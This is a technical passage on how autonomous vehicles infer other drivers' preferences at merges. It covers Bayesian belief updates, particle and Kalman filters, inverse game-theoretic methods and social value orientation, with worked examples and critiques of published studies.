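A car can store a belief, which is a probability for each candidate set of weights, and update it whenever the driver moves. This keeps the uncertainty that Sun and colleagues' lookup discards.

### The update rule

Let u₁, …, uₜ be the driver's actions so far and bₜ(θ) the probability of the weights θ given all of them. Bayes' rule separates the latest action from the rest:

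bₜ(θ) ∝ P(uₜ | θ, u₁, …, uₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(θ)

Suppose that θ and the current situation xₜ, which includes the ego car's own movement, cover everything that bears on the driver's next action. The earlier actions then drop out of the first factor:

bₜ(θ) ∝ P(uₜ | xₜ, θ) bₜ₋₁(θ)

The car multiplies its old belief by the likelihood of the latest movement, then rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one. It doesn't need to store earlier movements because the old belief already accounts for them.

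With two candidates, the update is simplest in terms of odds. At the merge, a hurried driver accelerates with probability 0.665 and a considerate one with probability 0.090, so one acceleration multiplies the odds of "hurried" by e², or about 7.4. From even odds, the belief in "hurried" rises to 0.881, and a second acceleration takes it to 0.982. A brake then divides the odds by the same factor and brings the belief back to 0.881. Holding speed has probability 0.245 for both drivers, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Each acceleration adds 2 to the log odds and each brake subtracts 2, so the order doesn't matter.

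### Where the belief starts

Before the driver has done anything, the car's belief is the reward distribution learned from recorded traffic. If that distribution is a set of clusters, each cluster's starting probability is its share of the drivers. If it is a set of 210 individual weight vectors, each can start at 1/210. Suppose that only one in ten drivers on this road is hurried. One acceleration then raises the probability of "hurried" from 0.1 to 0.45, and a second raises it to 0.86. Because the starting probability is low, the car needs more evidence before it favors "hurried" over the more common explanation.

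Sun and colleagues call their learned distribution a prior, but their printed algorithm doesn't use it as one. The algorithm ignores each cluster's share of drivers when it picks a cluster for a new driver, so a cluster with 5% of the drivers counts as much as one with 80%.

Updating from a poor starting belief can give a less accurate model of a driver than simply assuming self-interest. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes drivers at roundabouts by the weight they put on self-interest, courtesy (leaving the other driver's plans undisturbed) and confidence (keeping the other driver predictable). Wang and colleagues regenerated one second of each driver's motion and compared the squared error with that of a model in which everyone is purely self-interested. For cars entering the roundabout,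 updating cut the error by 16 to 19%, whatever the starting belief. For cars already inside, which were mostly self-interested, updating raised the error by 8% from a uniform start and by 11% from a start that favoured confidence. Only a start based on the measured share of time for which each motive had dominated clearly helped, cutting the error by 3%. Wang and colleagues describe no separate recordings for measuring those shares, so even the 3% may overstate the benefit.

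### Particles

Reward weights vary continuously, and a computer can't store a probability for every value. Wang and colleagues therefore draw a fixed set of candidate weight vectors at the start, multiply each candidate's probability by the likelihood of the driver's recent trajectory, and normalise. *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (Li, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) applies the same scheme to a single number, the balance between self-interest and courtesy. In two of its three simulated encounters, the estimate reached the true value within about a second. In the third, the ego car gave way early and stopped, so the other driver had little to react to and the probabilities changed more slowly. The simulated driver planned with the same algorithm that the ego car assumed, so estimates for real drivers will probably take longer.

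Fixed candidates have an obvious weakness. After a few updates nearly all the probability sits on the one or two that happen to lie closest to the driver, and the car has no way to try values in between. A particle filter replaces poor candidates as it goes. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, used one on a simulated motorway, where each driver followed the Intelligent Driver Model and a lane-changing rule with eight hidden parameters between them. Each particle is one guess at all eight. Every 0.75 seconds the filter goes through the same cycle:

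1. It moves each particle's imaginary driver forward by one time step, with a little random acceleration.
2. It weights each particle by exp(−Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the gap between predicted and observed speed and σ is 0.5 m/s. An error of 0.5 m/s gives a weight of 0.61, and an error of 1.5 m/s gives 0.01. A particle that predicted the wrong lane keeps only a fifth of its weight.
3. It divides the weights by their sum.
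4. It draws a new set of particles with probabilities equal to those weights, so good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.
5. It adds small random changes to a tenth of the new particles, because copying alone would never produce a new value.

Resampling at every step can discard good guesses by chance. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), which tracks a person taking back control from an automated car, resamples only when the effective number of particles, 1/Σw², falls below half the actual number. A thousand equally weighted particles have an effective number of 1,000. If one holds 90% of the weight, the effective number is about 1.2.

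Sunberg and colleagues use 1,000 particles per driver, which corresponds to a grid with fewer than three values for each of the eight parameters. Three seconds of driving give the filter only four observations. They also found that drivers spend most of their time near their desired speed, which makes that speed easy to estimate but the parameters that govern reactions to other cars hard to estimate. The difficulty disappeared when they simulated a population in which one "aggressiveness" number fixed all eight parameters, because measuring a driver's speed then revealed the other parameters. Real drivers' parameters are less closely correlated, but this result is still a good reason to learn the distribution of all the parameters jointly. If people who drive fast in the recordings also tend to close gaps, a few seconds of speed measurements help predict whether a driver will yield.

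### A cheaper belief with one peak

A Kalman filter represents the belief as a Gaussian (a bell curve) and stores only its mean and variance, plus the covariances if there are several hidden numbers. Each update requires only a short calculation, not a simulation of a thousand drivers. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) uses this approach to model a human driver. It adds one hidden driver characteristic to the positions and speeds the car already tracks, and approximates the driver's response by a straight line around the current state.

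A Kalman filter works well if drivers vary around a common average, but not if there are two distinct types. Let 0 stand for a considerate driver and 1 for a hurried one. If both are equally likely, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so it peaks at an average driver who doesn't exist. Contradictory evidence makes this error worse. Suppose the filter treats an acceleration as a noisy reading of 1 and a brake as a noisy reading of 0, where the noise also has standard deviation 0.5. After one of each, the exact belief is back at even odds between the two types. The filter's mean is also back at 0.5, but its standard deviation has shrunk to 0.29, so it now puts more probability near the average driver.

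Beliefs with two peaks can arise in ordinary traffic. In a simulation from *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one car followed another on a single lane, and the follower's desired speed came from one of two groups, centred on 6 and 14 m/s. When the car in front was slower than the follower wanted to go, the follower's preference could no longer be inferred from its speed, and the belief kept both peaks. A single Gaussian would centre on about 10 m/s, a speed that hardly any driver in the simulation wanted. The unscented Kalman filter, a variant for nonlinear models that other researchers have used in driving games, also allows only one peak.

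### Ten frames of one decision

The update rule assumes that each action is a separate choice. A car that records ten frames a second therefore counts a one-second acceleration as ten choices. If it starts from even odds and multiplies them by e² for each frame, it ends up at e²⁰, or about 485 million to one in favour of "hurried". But the driver made only one decision, so the odds should be e², or about 7.4 to one. At those odds, about one in eight drivers who accelerate this way is considerate, but the car gives that possibility almost no probability.

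Real driving is about as repetitive as this example. Zhou and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.57 across five seconds. If that correlation fades exponentially, fifty frames spread over those five seconds give about as much information about the driver's average deviation as 1.2 independent frames. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the persistence may be the stable trait that the car is estimating, but it is still far below fifty.

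Some algorithms add to the problem by counting the same frame repeatedly. As printed, the updates of Wang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues multiply the previous probabilities by the likelihood of a whole window of recent frames, then slide the window forward by one frame and multiply again. A frame that stays in the window for ten updates therefore counts ten times. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling* also uses overlapping windows, but it averages the log-likelihood over the frames in each window, so each frame counts once in total. Averaging does not correct for the similarity between neighbouring frames.

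The simplest fix is to update once per decision, or to divide the log-likelihood by the number of frames that a decision typically lasts. In the merge example, dividing by ten restores the correct factor of e². A more thorough fix is to include the correlation in the driver model. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (Kong, Zhang and Sun, 2026) compared models with independent and correlated noise on German motorway recordings. When a follower hangs back for several seconds, a model with independent noise has to attribute this to a preference for long gaps, whereas a model with correlated noise can also attribute it to a temporary lapse. For one recorded pair of cars, the model with independent noise inferred a driver who brakes gently and stops well short of the car in front, while the model with correlated noise inferred one who brakes harder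 and stops closer.

Predictions also improved, but it's hard to say by how much because the reported figures seem inconsistent. With correlated noise, the average error in the gap over ten seconds fell from 2.63 to 2.46 metres, and the median over individual test windows fell from 3.19 to 1.75 metres. Kong and colleagues describe the errors as having a long upper tail, which should put the median below the average, but without correlated noise the median (3.19) is above the average (2.63).

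### Drivers who change

Multiplying all the evidence assumes that θ never changes. If a driver accelerates ten times and then loses interest in the gap, the car must see the driver brake ten times before it returns to even odds. Methods that follow such changes give old evidence less weight. One uses only a window of recent actions, as Sun and colleagues do when they repeat the lookup on the last few steps. Another multiplies the old log odds by a forgetting factor below one before adding the new evidence. A third lets the hidden weights drift randomly between observations. With two types of driver, this means a small chance of switching type. The table gives the car's belief at the merge that the driver is "hurried".

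| Method | After 10 accelerations | After 1 brake | After 3 brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for change | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| Window of 5 actions | >0.999 | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| Forgetting factor 0.8 | >0.999 | 0.994 | 0.42 |
| Forgetting factor 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5% chance of switching per action | 0.992 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Faster updates make the estimate less stable. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, the car notices a change at once, but even a hurried driver brakes 9% of the time, and each brake erases what the car had learned. An estimate based on a window of recent frames is steadier after a single brake but then drops abruptly, because each new brake also pushes an old acceleration out of the window. This method also requires the car to store those frames and evaluate every candidate on all of them. A probability that the driver switches preferences is easier to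 interpret than a forgetting factor, but it has to match the frame rate. At ten frames a second, a 5% chance per frame would mean a switch every two seconds on average, whereas Wang and colleagues found that most drivers switched at most three times in an encounter.

Recent filters combine these techniques. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling* shifts every particle by a small random amount at each step and evaluates it on a sliding window. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, study repeated lane merges with the same person. They track the weight the person currently puts on progress and safety, along with the person's more slowly changing opinion of whether the robot car is assertive or yielding. Each guess about the opinion has its own set of guesses about the current weights. The model assumes that the opinion drifts gradually, with a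 small chance of a complete reset, and it counts older actions for less.

Mun and colleagues also deliberately slow the update. They replace only a fraction α of each particle's old weight with a weight based on recent evidence. With α = 0.2, the first acceleration at the merge would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.576 instead of 0.881. This stops one odd movement from eliminating good particles, but the update no longer follows Bayes' rule, and the resulting weights depend on α as well as on the driver.

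### One value or the whole belief

Many methods maintain a full probability distribution over a driver's preferences and then pass a single value to the planner. Suppose the driver on the main road has braked once, so the ego car assigns a probability of 0.881 to that driver being considerate. The ego car then has to predict how likely the driver is to accelerate next.

| What the car uses | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
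|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely weights | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Mean weights | 0.594 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Whole belief | 0.597 | 0.245 | 0.158 |

When the car uses its whole belief, it averages the two drivers' predictions. Using only the most likely weights leaves out the hurried driver and understates the risk of acceleration by almost half. Using the mean weights comes closer here, but at even odds they describe the indifferent average driver. Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Mun and colleagues all use the mean, which is reasonable once the belief has narrowed to a single peak but least reasonable at the start of a merge.

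Jain and colleagues compared planning with the most likely value to planning with the whole belief in a simulated junction, where an oncoming driver might go straight or turn left across the ego car's path. In the hardest trials, where that driver turned left and arrived first, the ego car collided in 0.78% of cases when it planned with the most likely value and in none when it planned with the whole belief. If there were 129 of these trials, which would fit the published percentages, the difference is a single collision. The difference is more convincing in the trials where the ego car arrived first, where it collided in 2.24% of cases with the most likely value and 0.86% with the whole belief.

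The starting belief made a much larger difference. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the value that best explains the observed motion and ignores how common that value is, led to collisions in 17.05% of the hardest trials. Drawing a guess from the starting belief without watching the other driver led to collisions in 17.83%. Before the driver begins to turn, going straight and turning left explain the motion about equally well, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is close to arbitrary.

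Sunberg and colleagues found a similar gap on their motorway when the drivers' parameters varied independently. Planning with the single most likely particle was hardly better than assuming everyone drives normally, whereas planning with the whole belief gave about half the benefit of knowing the parameters exactly. The whole-belief planner also accounted for information it might gain later, so not all of the gain came from using the whole belief.

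### Learning to infer

A particle filter does its computation while the car waits for the result. This is practical when each particle needs one evaluation of a formula, but much less practical when each requires solving a planning problem for two cars that react to each other. Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network on many encounters to turn a short stretch of motion directly into a belief about the driver. The car then only has to run the network.

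Jain and colleagues trained their model for about 14 hours on a 32-core desktop computer, using 560 simulated encounters without labels for what the drivers wanted. The trained model took about 7 milliseconds to draw 1,000 samples from the belief about a driver's preferences, well within the 100 milliseconds between frames at ten frames a second. It achieves this speed without restricting the belief to a single Gaussian, so the samples can form two peaks. Each belief is based on a sliding window of the last 15 time steps.

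A network can also use evidence that is hard to write into a likelihood formula. Jain and colleagues gave a second version of their network a camera image as well as the motion, in simulated traffic where blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. The collision rate in the hardest trials fell from 1.57% to zero, because the belief was already narrow when the other car came into view. On real roads, a turn signal provides similar evidence.

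Kong and colleagues provide evidence from real drivers. They drew parameters for the Intelligent Driver Model, simulated a follower behind a recorded lead car, and trained a network to recover the parameters from the follower's motion. Given 15 seconds of a new driver's motion, the network produces a probability distribution over that driver's parameters in one pass. In the ten-second simulations that followed, its average gap error was 2.46 to 2.63 metres, compared with 3.38 to 3.96 metres for two established methods that fit one set of parameters to everybody. These results show the value of estimating parameters for each driver, but not how closely the network matches an exact calculation, which Kong and colleagues left out because it would take too much computation at that scale.

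A particle filter can evaluate any driver the model can describe, but a trained network relies on shortcuts learned from simulated drivers and situations, so it may return a narrow belief for a driver unlike any in its training. Faster computing also can't make up for too little evidence. When Kong and colleagues shortened the observed history, errors rose sharply, and networks that differed only in their random starting values disagreed most. The researchers settled on a 15-second history, about five times as long as the ego car may have on its ramp.

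## How can a driver's reward be inferred when that driver is also reacting to the car?

An ego car uses a driver's movements to update its belief about what the driver wants. At a merge, though, the driver is partly reacting to the ego car. A driver who brakes may be considerate, or may have had little choice because the ego car cut in.

The likelihood therefore has to depend on the ego car's action too. With u for the driver's action, a for the ego car's action and x for the situation before either of them moves,

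P(u | x, a, θ) = exp(−β C(x, a, u, θ)) / Σ exp(−β C(x, a, u′, θ))

The sum covers everything the driver could have done in response to a. In the merge example, braking, holding speed and accelerating had closeness values of 0, 1 and 2. If the ego car pulls out so sharply that these values become 0, 6 and 12, the considerate driver brakes almost every time, but the hurried driver's probability of braking also rises, from 0.09 to 0.79. Seeing the driver brake once therefore raises the probability that the driver is considerate from 0.5 to only 0.56. If the ego car used the old likelihoods, it would raise that probability to 0.88 and mistake a forced reaction for patience.

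If the ego car instead stays on the ramp and shows no sign of merging, closeness is zero for all three actions. Even a considerate driver then accelerates about half the time, so one acceleration raises the belief that the driver is hurried only to 0.61, compared with 0.88 when the ego car is trying to merge.

This formula assumes that the driver knows a when choosing u, but drivers respond to what they saw a moment ago and to what they expect next. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed each driver a delay of up to three seconds in perceiving other cars, which significantly improved the model's fit to recorded traffic. A driver may also brake for a merge that the ego car never attempts. The likelihood should then use the action the driver expected, which no sensor can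 measure. That expectation depends on what the driver thinks the ego car wants, which may depend on what the driver thinks the ego car expects, and so on.

Predicting the driver's path first and then planning around it as if it were fixed avoids the regress. But Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020), in *LUCIDGames*, warn that this can leave a car frozen in place, because it finds no safe path if it assumes that nobody will ever make room. Jain and colleagues point out that when the ego car changes its plan, the prediction behind that plan may change too. Two models from game theory treat both cars' choices together.

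### Leader-follower and Nash models

Suppose the ego car can pull out or wait, and the driver on the main road can brake or keep going. In each cell, the first number is the ego car's cost and the second is the driver's.

| | Driver brakes | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car pulls out | 0, 2 | 10, 10 |
| Ego car waits | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

In a leader-follower model, or Stackelberg game, one side commits to an action and the other sees it and chooses the best response. If the ego car leads and pulls out, the driver brakes, because braking has a cost of 2 and keeping going has a cost of 10. If the ego car waits, the driver keeps going. The ego car's own cost is 0 in the first outcome and 3 in the second, so it pulls out. If the driver leads, the driver keeps going and the ego car waits, so going first is an advantage. Lin and Tian describe early work that used such games for car-following,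 lane changes and merging on motorways.

The follower only needs to see what the ego car is doing and know their own penalties, unless they are courteous and also care about the ego car's penalties. The leader must know the follower's penalties. If the follower's penalty for braking is 12 instead of 2, the follower keeps going even when the ego car pulls out, and both incur a penalty of 10. The ego car's plan also fails if the follower is looking the other way.

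A Nash equilibrium has no leader. It is a set of actions from which nobody can gain by changing their own action alone. With Jᵢ for the cost to car i, uᵢ* for its equilibrium action and u₋ᵢ* for everyone else's, the condition is

Jᵢ(uᵢ*, u₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ*) for every alternative uᵢ

In the table, "pull out, brake" satisfies this condition, and so does "wait, keep going". A Nash model assumes that the driver knows both their own costs and the ego car's, and that both sides settle on the same equilibrium when there are several. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) studies a similar game, in which each car chooses Go or Wait, but uses a correlated equilibrium. In that model, a shared signal can indicate who goes first, and neither side gains by ignoring it. On a road, this signal could be a priority rule.

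Different driver rewards can also lead to the same equilibrium. The ego car waiting while the other driver keeps going is an equilibrium whether braking lowers that driver's reward by 2 or by 12. If the ego car always waits, drivers with either reward will keep going, and their behavior won't show which of them would have made room.

The choice of model affects the estimated weights even when the observed movements are the same. Suppose two cars are heading for the same place and the gap between them is 4 metres too short. The ego car speeds up by a m/s and the driver slows by u m/s, which after one second leaves a shortfall of 4 − a − u metres. The ego car's cost is (4 − a − u)² + a². The driver's is (4 − a − u)² + θu², where θ is how much the driver minds slowing down. For any a, the driver's best response is

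u = (4 − a) / (1 + θ)

If θ = 1, the ego car speeds up by 1.33 m/s and the driver slows by 1.33 m/s at the Nash equilibrium. If the ego car leads, it speeds up by only 0.8 m/s because it can rely on the driver to slow by 1.6 m/s. Now suppose the ego car leads and speeds up by 0.8 m/s, but the driver expects the Nash outcome and slows by 1.33 m/s. If the ego car assumes that the driver saw and responded to its actual speed change, the formula gives θ = 1.4, which overestimates how much the driver minds slowing down by 40%. The driver slowed by less than 1.6 m/s only because they expected the ego car to speed up more.

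Khakpour and colleagues cite earlier traffic recordings that show both simultaneous and sequential responses, so the choice of model remains open. A driver who arrives second at a junction may well behave as a follower, but two drivers who reach a merge side by side have no obvious leader.

### Solving a game for every guess

LUCIDGames uses the Nash model and estimates the other drivers' objectives while the ego car is driving. It represents its belief about each driver as a Gaussian over three numbers: the desired speed, the desired position across the road (in effect the lane), and a weight γ on staying clear of other cars. Le Cleac'h and colleagues call γ the aggressiveness parameter, although a larger γ describes a less aggressive driver. Each driver's cost is the sum of squared deviations from the desired state, squared steering and acceleration inputs, and γ times a penalty for coming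 too close to another car.

The next movement depends on these numbers through the solution of a game, so the ego car can't calculate the dependence directly. The unscented Kalman filter instead uses a small set of guesses, called sigma points. One is at the mean of the belief, and the rest lie in pairs on either side of it. With q unknown numbers there are 2q + 1 guesses, which makes 7 for one other car and 19 for three. For each guess, a game solver computes a Nash equilibrium from the previous positions and speeds, and the first step of that equilibrium gives a predicted current state. The filter then shifts the belief towards the guesses whose predictions were most accurate.

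In an example with one unknown, the ego car's estimate of a driver's desired speed is 25 m/s, with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, and the driver is currently doing 25 m/s. The games for desired speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s predict that the driver's next speed will be 24.8, 25.0 and 25.2 m/s, respectively. The measured speed is 25.1 m/s, with an error of about 0.1 m/s. To calculate the gain, the filter divides the covariance between the desired and predicted speeds, which is 1, by the sum of the prediction variance (0.04) and the measurement variance (0.01). The gain is 20, so the 0.1 m/s difference between the measured and predicted speeds raises the estimate by 2 m/s, to 27 m/s. The standard deviation falls from 5 to 2.2 m/s.

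The printed algorithm omits the measurement variance, which is 0.01 in this example. Without it, the standard deviation would fall to zero after one observation. The printed closeness penalty also has its terms reversed, so it penalises cars for being far apart. The intended meaning is clear from the surrounding text, but either formula would fail if implemented as printed.

The filter lets the parameters drift slightly between observations. The starting belief in the experiments was deliberately vague, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 25 for every parameter. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest that IRL on recorded traffic could supply a better starting belief.

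To plan, the ego car solves one more game, with the other drivers' parameters set to their estimated means. A cautious version also uses the spread of the belief. It fits an ellipse around each driver's predicted positions, for example one that covers 95% of the distribution, and keeps the ego car outside it. This adds almost no computation because the games solved for the sigma points already contain the predicted paths. In one simulation, the ego car and a human driver both had to get around an obstacle. At first the ellipse covered both the paths where the human cut in and those where the human held back, so the ego car slowed down, which it did not do in the version without ellipses. As the belief narrowed, the ellipse shrank and the ego car went ahead.

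### What the LUCIDGames simulations show

The tests covered overtaking, merging from a ramp and avoiding an obstacle, in 50 simulations with random starting positions and driver parameters. Within 12 seconds, the median error in desired speed fell by a factor of about 100 and the error in desired lane by a factor of about 20, while the error in aggressiveness only halved.

Aggressiveness is harder to learn because the closeness penalty is zero until two cars are near each other. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this matters little, since the parameter affects predictions only when the cars are close, which is also when it becomes observable. That argument works for predicting the next few metres, but it is weaker for an ego car at a merge, which must decide whether to approach a driver before seeing how that driver reacts to being approached.

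Predictions improved much faster than the parameter estimates did. The error in the predicted path over the next three seconds started at around 4 metres and within about one second was close to that of a planner that knew the true objectives. A much simpler forecast, that every car continues straight at constant speed, was almost as good for overtaking. The game-based forecast was clearly better at the ramp, and in the obstacle test it had about half the error of the simpler one once the estimate had settled. Modelling the interaction therefore helped mainly where drivers had to negotiate.

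Updating both the belief and the plan took the following time on a 16-core processor.

| Cars in the game | Updates per second | Average time (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 132 | 7.55 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 38 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 11 | 87.3 | 94.0 |

The number of games grows in proportion to the number of cars, and the work for each game grows with the cube of the number of cars. The standard deviations of the update times are larger than the averages, so some updates must take far longer than average. With four cars, a planner that needs a new answer every 100 milliseconds would sometimes not get one in time.

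The accuracy results also tell us less about real drivers than they seem to. The simulated drivers chose their actions by solving for Nash equilibria, with costs of the same form that the ego car was estimating. The paper says in one place that they knew the true objectives of everyone on the road, and in another that they had noisy estimates. Either way, the experiment shows that the filter can recover costs that the researchers put into the simulation, but not that real drivers behave according to such costs. Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated drivers this way because recorded drivers can't react to anything a new ego car does, and drivers simulated with standard car-following formulas react too simply to reproduce lane changes or nudging.

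### Inverse games from incomplete observations

Estimating objectives from observed play is called an inverse game. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, note that LUCIDGames relies on exact measurements of every car's state. Their own method needs only noisy and partial ones, such as positions and headings without speeds. It searches for the weights θ, the true states x and the control inputs u all at once:

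maximise P(y | x, u), subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium for θ

Here y stands for the sensor readings. The constraint helps fill in what the sensors missed, because only some speeds are consistent with each driver minimizing their own cost. Checking for a full equilibrium is too slow, so the method checks only that no driver could lower their cost by slightly changing their own inputs. It therefore finds local equilibria, and the result can depend on the starting guess.

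The 2023 extension, *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations in Dynamic Games* by Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, compares this joint search with an older two-stage method, which first cleans up the measurements and then looks for weights that explain them. On 880 simulated recordings of two cars avoiding each other, the two-stage method produced unusable weights 104 times with speed measurements and 218 times without them. The joint method produced usable weights every time.

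The 2023 version can also learn partway through an encounter. In one test, a car turned left early to avoid another car it would meet later. The joint method included the rest of the encounter in its game and explained the turn by a moderate dislike of closeness. The two-stage method treated the last observation as the end of the game, so it could explain the early turn only by an extreme dislike of closeness, and it wrongly predicted that the two cars would rush apart. A driver who slows well before a ramp poses the same problem, because the reason for slowing is a meeting that has not happened yet.

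In a five-car motorway demonstration, Peters and colleagues used the last five seconds of observations to predict the next ten. Their method returns a single best set of weights without a measure of uncertainty. The data again came from simulated drivers who followed Nash equilibria.

A single encounter may provide too little evidence to estimate the weights well, even when the model is correct. In a simulated three-car junction, *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) reports an average trajectory error of 0.10 with 100 demonstrations and 0.47 with 20. An ego car at a merge has only part of one demonstration to learn from. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) tests how well recovered weights carry over to slightly different conditions by adding random errors to the weights and to the vehicles' dynamics. The resulting change in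 cost grew steadily up to an error level of 0.075 and much faster beyond it.

### Beliefs with several peaks

The Gaussian belief in LUCIDGames has only one peak, and a particle filter would have to solve a game for every particle. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) avoids both limits with amortised inference, solving games only during training. One neural network compresses the observed motion into a distribution over a hidden code, and another turns samples of that code into guesses about the driver's objective. During training, a game solver converts each guess into trajectories, and the training procedure adjusts the networks until the trajectories resemble the recorded ones. The adjustments depend on how the equilibrium moves when the guess changes slightly, which the procedure calculates from the equations that define the equilibrium.

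Jain and colleagues later extended this method to camera images. Their junction results without images first appeared in the 2024 paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence for those results. With four cars, Liu and colleagues report about 150 belief updates per second. Comparing this with LUCIDGames' 11 is not quite fair, because the 11 includes planning while the 150 covers only inference.

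The junction tests also infer only part of the other driver's reward, which is where that driver is going. The weights on control effort and collisions are fixed and known. Inferring that a driver wants to turn left is easier than inferring how much delay that driver would accept to let someone in.

Still, one problem in the simulations occurred only when both cars reacted to each other. When they reached the junction at nearly the same time and the ego car planned using only its most likely guess about the other driver's reward, both cars sometimes accelerated and then both braked. The ego car avoided this when it planned using its full probability distribution over the driver's possible rewards.

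### Adapting a policy to new drivers

Even with good estimates of everyone's weights, the ego car still has to work out how to drive among those drivers. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026) prepares for this with meta-learning, which trains a policy to be easy to adjust. Its example is a forced merge involving the ego car and its eight nearest neighbours. Each neighbour has its own weight on keeping to its desired speed, with a higher weight making for a more aggressive driver, and every combination of weights defines a different game.

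Training looks for network parameters φ from which one small adjustment gives a good policy in a new game m:

φ′ = φ + η ∇Φₘ(φ)

Here η is the step size and Φₘ is the potential of the game, a single score for all nine cars. When one car changes its policy, Φₘ changes by exactly as much as that car's own expected reward, so following one gradient improves every car's policy. Games have a potential only under special conditions. In this game, the penalty for a conflict between two cars is the same for both, so drivers can differ in how much they care about their own speed but not in how much they dislike the same narrow gap.

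After about ten gradient steps, the adapted policy matched policies trained specifically for each of three test games. Across 5,000 further tests, it had no collisions, compared with six for an ordinary pretrained policy that also adapted. The tests used only 50 combinations of driver weights, so a few difficult combinations could account for all six collisions. The collision-free policy had higher mean jerk, at 0.64 m/s³ compared with 0.12. The exact figure, 0.6424, also appears as the pretrained policy's mean acceleration, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

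In Yan and colleagues' method, the ego car must have the neighbours' weights before it can take the first gradient step, because the weights are part of Φₘ. The method does not infer them from the neighbours' movements, so an estimator such as LUCIDGames would have to do that first.

| Work | What it estimates | Form of the estimate | Computation while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Cleac'h and colleagues | Desired speed, lane, aggressiveness | Gaussian | One game per guess, 7 to 19 guesses |
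| Peters and colleagues | Reward weights and unmeasured states | Single best value | One large optimisation |
| Liu and colleagues | Destination or desired speed | Samples, with several peaks if needed | Neural networks only, about 7 ms |
| Yan and colleagues | Nothing, since the weights are given | None | About ten gradient steps |

All four assume that the other drivers act as if they were solving the same kind of game, and all four tested this on simulated drivers who behaved that way.

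### Does the game describe real drivers?

Khakpour and colleagues fitted a Nash game to the recorded movements of 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C., with ten parameters per vehicle. They use the equilibrium to compute how conflicts get resolved, and don't claim that drivers solve games. To test whether the interaction mattered, they compared the game with two versions of the model that changed only how the cars were linked. The game's average position error was 0.33 metres lower than when the cars planned independently and 0.32 metres lower than when they cooperated. Both differences were statistically significant, but small beside the game's error of 7.42 metres on vehicles not used in the fitting. An average over ordinary junction traffic probably understates the benefit in tight encounters, where reactions matter most.

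Solving a typical interaction took 2.1 seconds, which is fast enough for a traffic simulator but about twenty times too slow for a car that replans every tenth of a second. The weight on avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic, the parameter most relevant to an ego car at a merge, also could not be identified from the recordings. That weight mattered a great deal in simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, and 43% of those simulated conflicts ended in a collision. The collisions disappeared only after Khakpour and colleagues set the conflict and steering weights from safety and comfort targets and strengthened the penalty for contact.

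## How well can a car tell who will give way at a merge?

Whether a driver on the main road makes room for the ego car depends on things no sensor can measure. The driver may hate losing speed or have time to spare, and may or may not care that the ego car is running out of ramp. Some drivers haven't seen the ego car, or expect it to wait. Drivers can signal a lane change with the indicator, but cars have no comparable signal for yielding, as *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out.

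The considerate and hurried drivers in the earlier examples differed only in how they weighed their own delay against their closeness to another car. Neither cared whether the ego car got in. The considerate driver brakes to avoid a near miss rather than to let the ego car in, so a model of giving way needs another term for whether the ego car gets in.

### Counting the other driver's reward

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

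total reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and ignores the other person's reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, counts both rewards equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other person's. A competitive driver has a negative angle, around −45°, and gains when the other person loses.

Suppose that braking lets the ego car in and gives the driver a reward of −2 and the ego car a reward of 0. If the driver keeps going, the ego car has to wait, and the rewards are 0 for the driver and −3 for the ego car. The total reward is then −2 cos φ for braking and −3 sin φ for keeping going, so braking is better once φ exceeds about 34°. The last column of the table is calculated with the noisily rational formula, using β = 1.

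| Driver | φ | Reward for braking | Reward for keeping going | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −1.41 | 2.12 | 0.03 |
| Egoistic | 0° | −2.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Prosocial | 45° | −1.41 | −2.12 | 0.67 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0.00 | −3.00 | 0.95 |

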